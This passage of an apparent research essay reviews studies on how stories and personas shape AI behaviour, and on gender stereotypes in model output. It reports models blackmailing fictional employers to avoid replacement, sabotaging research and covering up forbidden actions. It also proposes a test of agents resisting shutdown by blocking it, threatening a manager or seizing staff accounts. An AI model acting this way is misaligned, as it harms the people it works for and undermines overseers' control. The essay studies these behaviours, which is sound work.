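AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on fake articles saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks. The model cheated more, but even simple further training aimed at its behavior removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" of human writing, and that if stories do shape machines, companies can leave out the bad ones or add a million good ones.

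This reply's main weakness is its assumption that later training will cover the situations a model eventually faces. A reader made this point in a comment under the post, suggesting that a model may fall back on characters from the earlier stage when it ends up far outside anything it practiced. Anthropic's researchers have since reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail tests.

### Stories of AI behaving well

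*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why Claude had blackmailed fictional employers. Nearly all the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were conversations, and hardly any were tasks in which the model used tools on its own. The researchers think that a model put in charge of a company's email therefore treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

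In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had some other name than when it was called Claude, though misbehavior was still common under the name Claude. The task and temptations were the same, so changing the persona's name was enough to change the model's conduct. The researchers picked the other names at random and were not comparing men's names with women's.

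They then had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The narrator explained the character's reasons and showed it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm. Training on a fairly small set of these stories, about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words), significantly reduced misbehavior. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for its results.

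So fiction can improve a model's conduct, but this does not show that fiction caused the bad conduct. To show that, researchers would have to train a new model on text without science fiction. Tice and colleagues came close when they filtered out most text about AI and found that their small models became less misaligned, but the removed text also included news, research and arguments about safety.

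There is a rival explanation, at least for Google's model Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced its behavior in the same blackmail scenario largely to a "teacher", another model whose answers Google had used as training examples. The blackmail went away when they had a different teacher answer a small set of the prompts, but not when they deleted those prompts. Gemini seems to have inherited the behavior from the teacher's answers, in a way the researchers could not fully explain. The teacher may still have learned it from stories.

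Kutasov and colleagues got even better results by teaching Claude the reasons for good behavior. Training Claude on examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, brought it down to about 1 percent.

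To produce the examples with reasoning, the researchers tried several descriptions of the character they wanted. In one, they simply told the model to defer to human judgment. In the most effective, they told it to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue "loudly" against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. That character is not much like the coy, obliging one that Siri's writers created in 2011. An assistant that argues with its user but accepts the decision may seem less feminine, by the usual stereotypes, than one that agrees with everything, but it may well be safer.

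Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Kutasov and colleagues had run into the same problem with generalization. When they trained a model on temptations close to the test, it improved on the test but not in a wider audit. Training on advice conversations carried over much better, though they showed this only for the situations they checked. A model given a kind character, maternal or otherwise, may therefore not stay kind in every job a company gives it.

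### Men with plans, women with feelings

If models learn how AIs behave from human writing, they should learn how men and women behave from it too. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared stories written by 250 American crowdworkers in 2019 with stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Both continued a story in which a human creates an artificial human and then either the creator or somebody else falls in love with it. The prompt did not give any character a gender.

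The creator was a woman in 10 percent of the stories written by people and 25 percent of those written by models. Most of the difference came from GPT-4, which made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories. The artificial human's gender differed less between the two groups. It was male in 26.8 percent of the stories by people and 22.5 percent of those by models.

Beguš notes that GPT-3 wrote more male characters than female ones, as books tend to do. GPT-4 did not, even though it also learned from books. OpenAI had put a lot of work into model behavior between the two, so developers can evidently change some of the gender coding a model picks up.

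Only the human writers' stories dealt with loneliness, obsession and violence between humans and machines. The models' stories nearly always presented the romance as good and ended with a moral, such as "love knows no boundaries". This suggests that the models had not learned to make every AI character turn on its maker, though the prompt asked for a love story and OpenAI had trained its chatbot to be pleasant. Sweet stories also don't rule out harmful behavior, since GPT-4's successors could write them and still blackmail a fictional engineer.

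Newer models still write stereotyped stories. *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a June opinion article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, described the results of giving 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The chatbots gave men plans, ambitions and futures, and gave women emotions, relationships and people to look after. A stricter test would give the chatbots identical prompts with only the name changed and have readers rate the stories with the names hidden. The pattern is still quite different from GPT-4's female inventors, but both findings could be true, since a model can make a woman a scientist and then write mostly about her feelings.

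Models also show stereotypes about risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which two models judged the risk attitudes of imaginary investors. Both tended to classify men as risk-loving and women as risk-averse, which matches the average difference in many studies of people. But the models were judging others, and a model that classifies women as risk-averse might not avoid risk when playing a woman.

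### What personas do to risk-taking

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas, including several based on gender, and asked them questions from five collections on subjects ranging from mathematics to moral values. Rewording a prompt often changes a model's answers, so the researchers also tried 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant" for comparison. In every model and collection, the answers varied more across the personas than across the rewordings. Personas therefore affect what models write, but this finding covers the whole set of personas and does not isolate the effect of gender.

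Studies of risk go beyond questions and answers, though none of these three compared male and female personas. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled in a simulation as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Its average risk scores were 17.5, 40.2 and 63.4. Dividing the gap between rich and poor by the typical spread of scores within the two groups gives the size of the effect:

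(63.36 − 17.53) / 11.05 = 4.15

Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The study concludes that the model was drawing on what it had learned about how poor people take risks, rather than working out which bets would benefit a poor person.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested models in a game based on a race between AI developers. Switching from the least to the most risk-loving of six personas raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The study treats such a persona as a strong instruction, not as evidence that the model has a stable taste for risk. That seems right, since a model told to love risk is following instructions when it takes risks.

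The prompts "you are a woman" and "you are poor" do not mention risk, so if a gender label changed how a model gambled, the change would have to come from associations learned in training, as the effect of wealth labels apparently did. Given the associations models have with investors, it is reasonable to guess that female personas would gamble less.

Even if that guess is right, they would not necessarily seek less power. People who dislike risk buy insurance and keep savings. For similar reasons, a cautious agent might be more likely than a reckless one to avoid being switched off or to gather spare resources. Researchers would have to measure power-seeking directly.

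### A test of power-seeking

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) has a design that other researchers could adapt. Its agents searched for food in a simulated world with predators, learning from experience how often each place was dangerous. To check that personas changed the agents' willingness to take risks, the researchers wrote eight, from very cautious to very bold, and ran 50 agents with each persona for 120 rounds. The persona was the only text that differed between agents, and none of the personas mentioned food or predators.

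To test for power-seeking, researchers could have an agent manage the files of a fictional office. The agent would then learn that a manager plans to shut it down before it finishes. It could accept the shutdown, object politely, block it, or threaten the manager with something it had found in the files. It could also take control of the staff's accounts. Because that wouldn't help with the filing, it would be evidence of a dominance drive.

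The researchers would give the agent a man's name, such as Jack, in some runs and a woman's name, such as Emma, in others. They would use dozens of each so that no single famous character could skew the result. In tests of Anthropic's models, they should use a label such as "Agent 12" as the neutral comparison rather than Claude, because that name brings out a character with its own safety training. They would also need to vary manner separately from gender, so that some Jacks are deferential and some Emmas are blunt. Otherwise they could not tell whether an effect came from the woman's name or from an instruction to be agreeable.

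The experiment would have to be large. Suppose Emma blocks the shutdown in 20 percent of runs and Jack in 25 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, the researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

runs for each gender. Runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, so they should spread these over many different offices and jobs. They should also repeat the test on models from several companies, since an effect in one model might come from a quirk of its training.

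A second experiment could test the stories instead of the labels. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of their stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same stories, except that the AI would be a mother in the first copy's version, a father in the second's and simply a carer in the third's. They could then put each copy in charge of the office.
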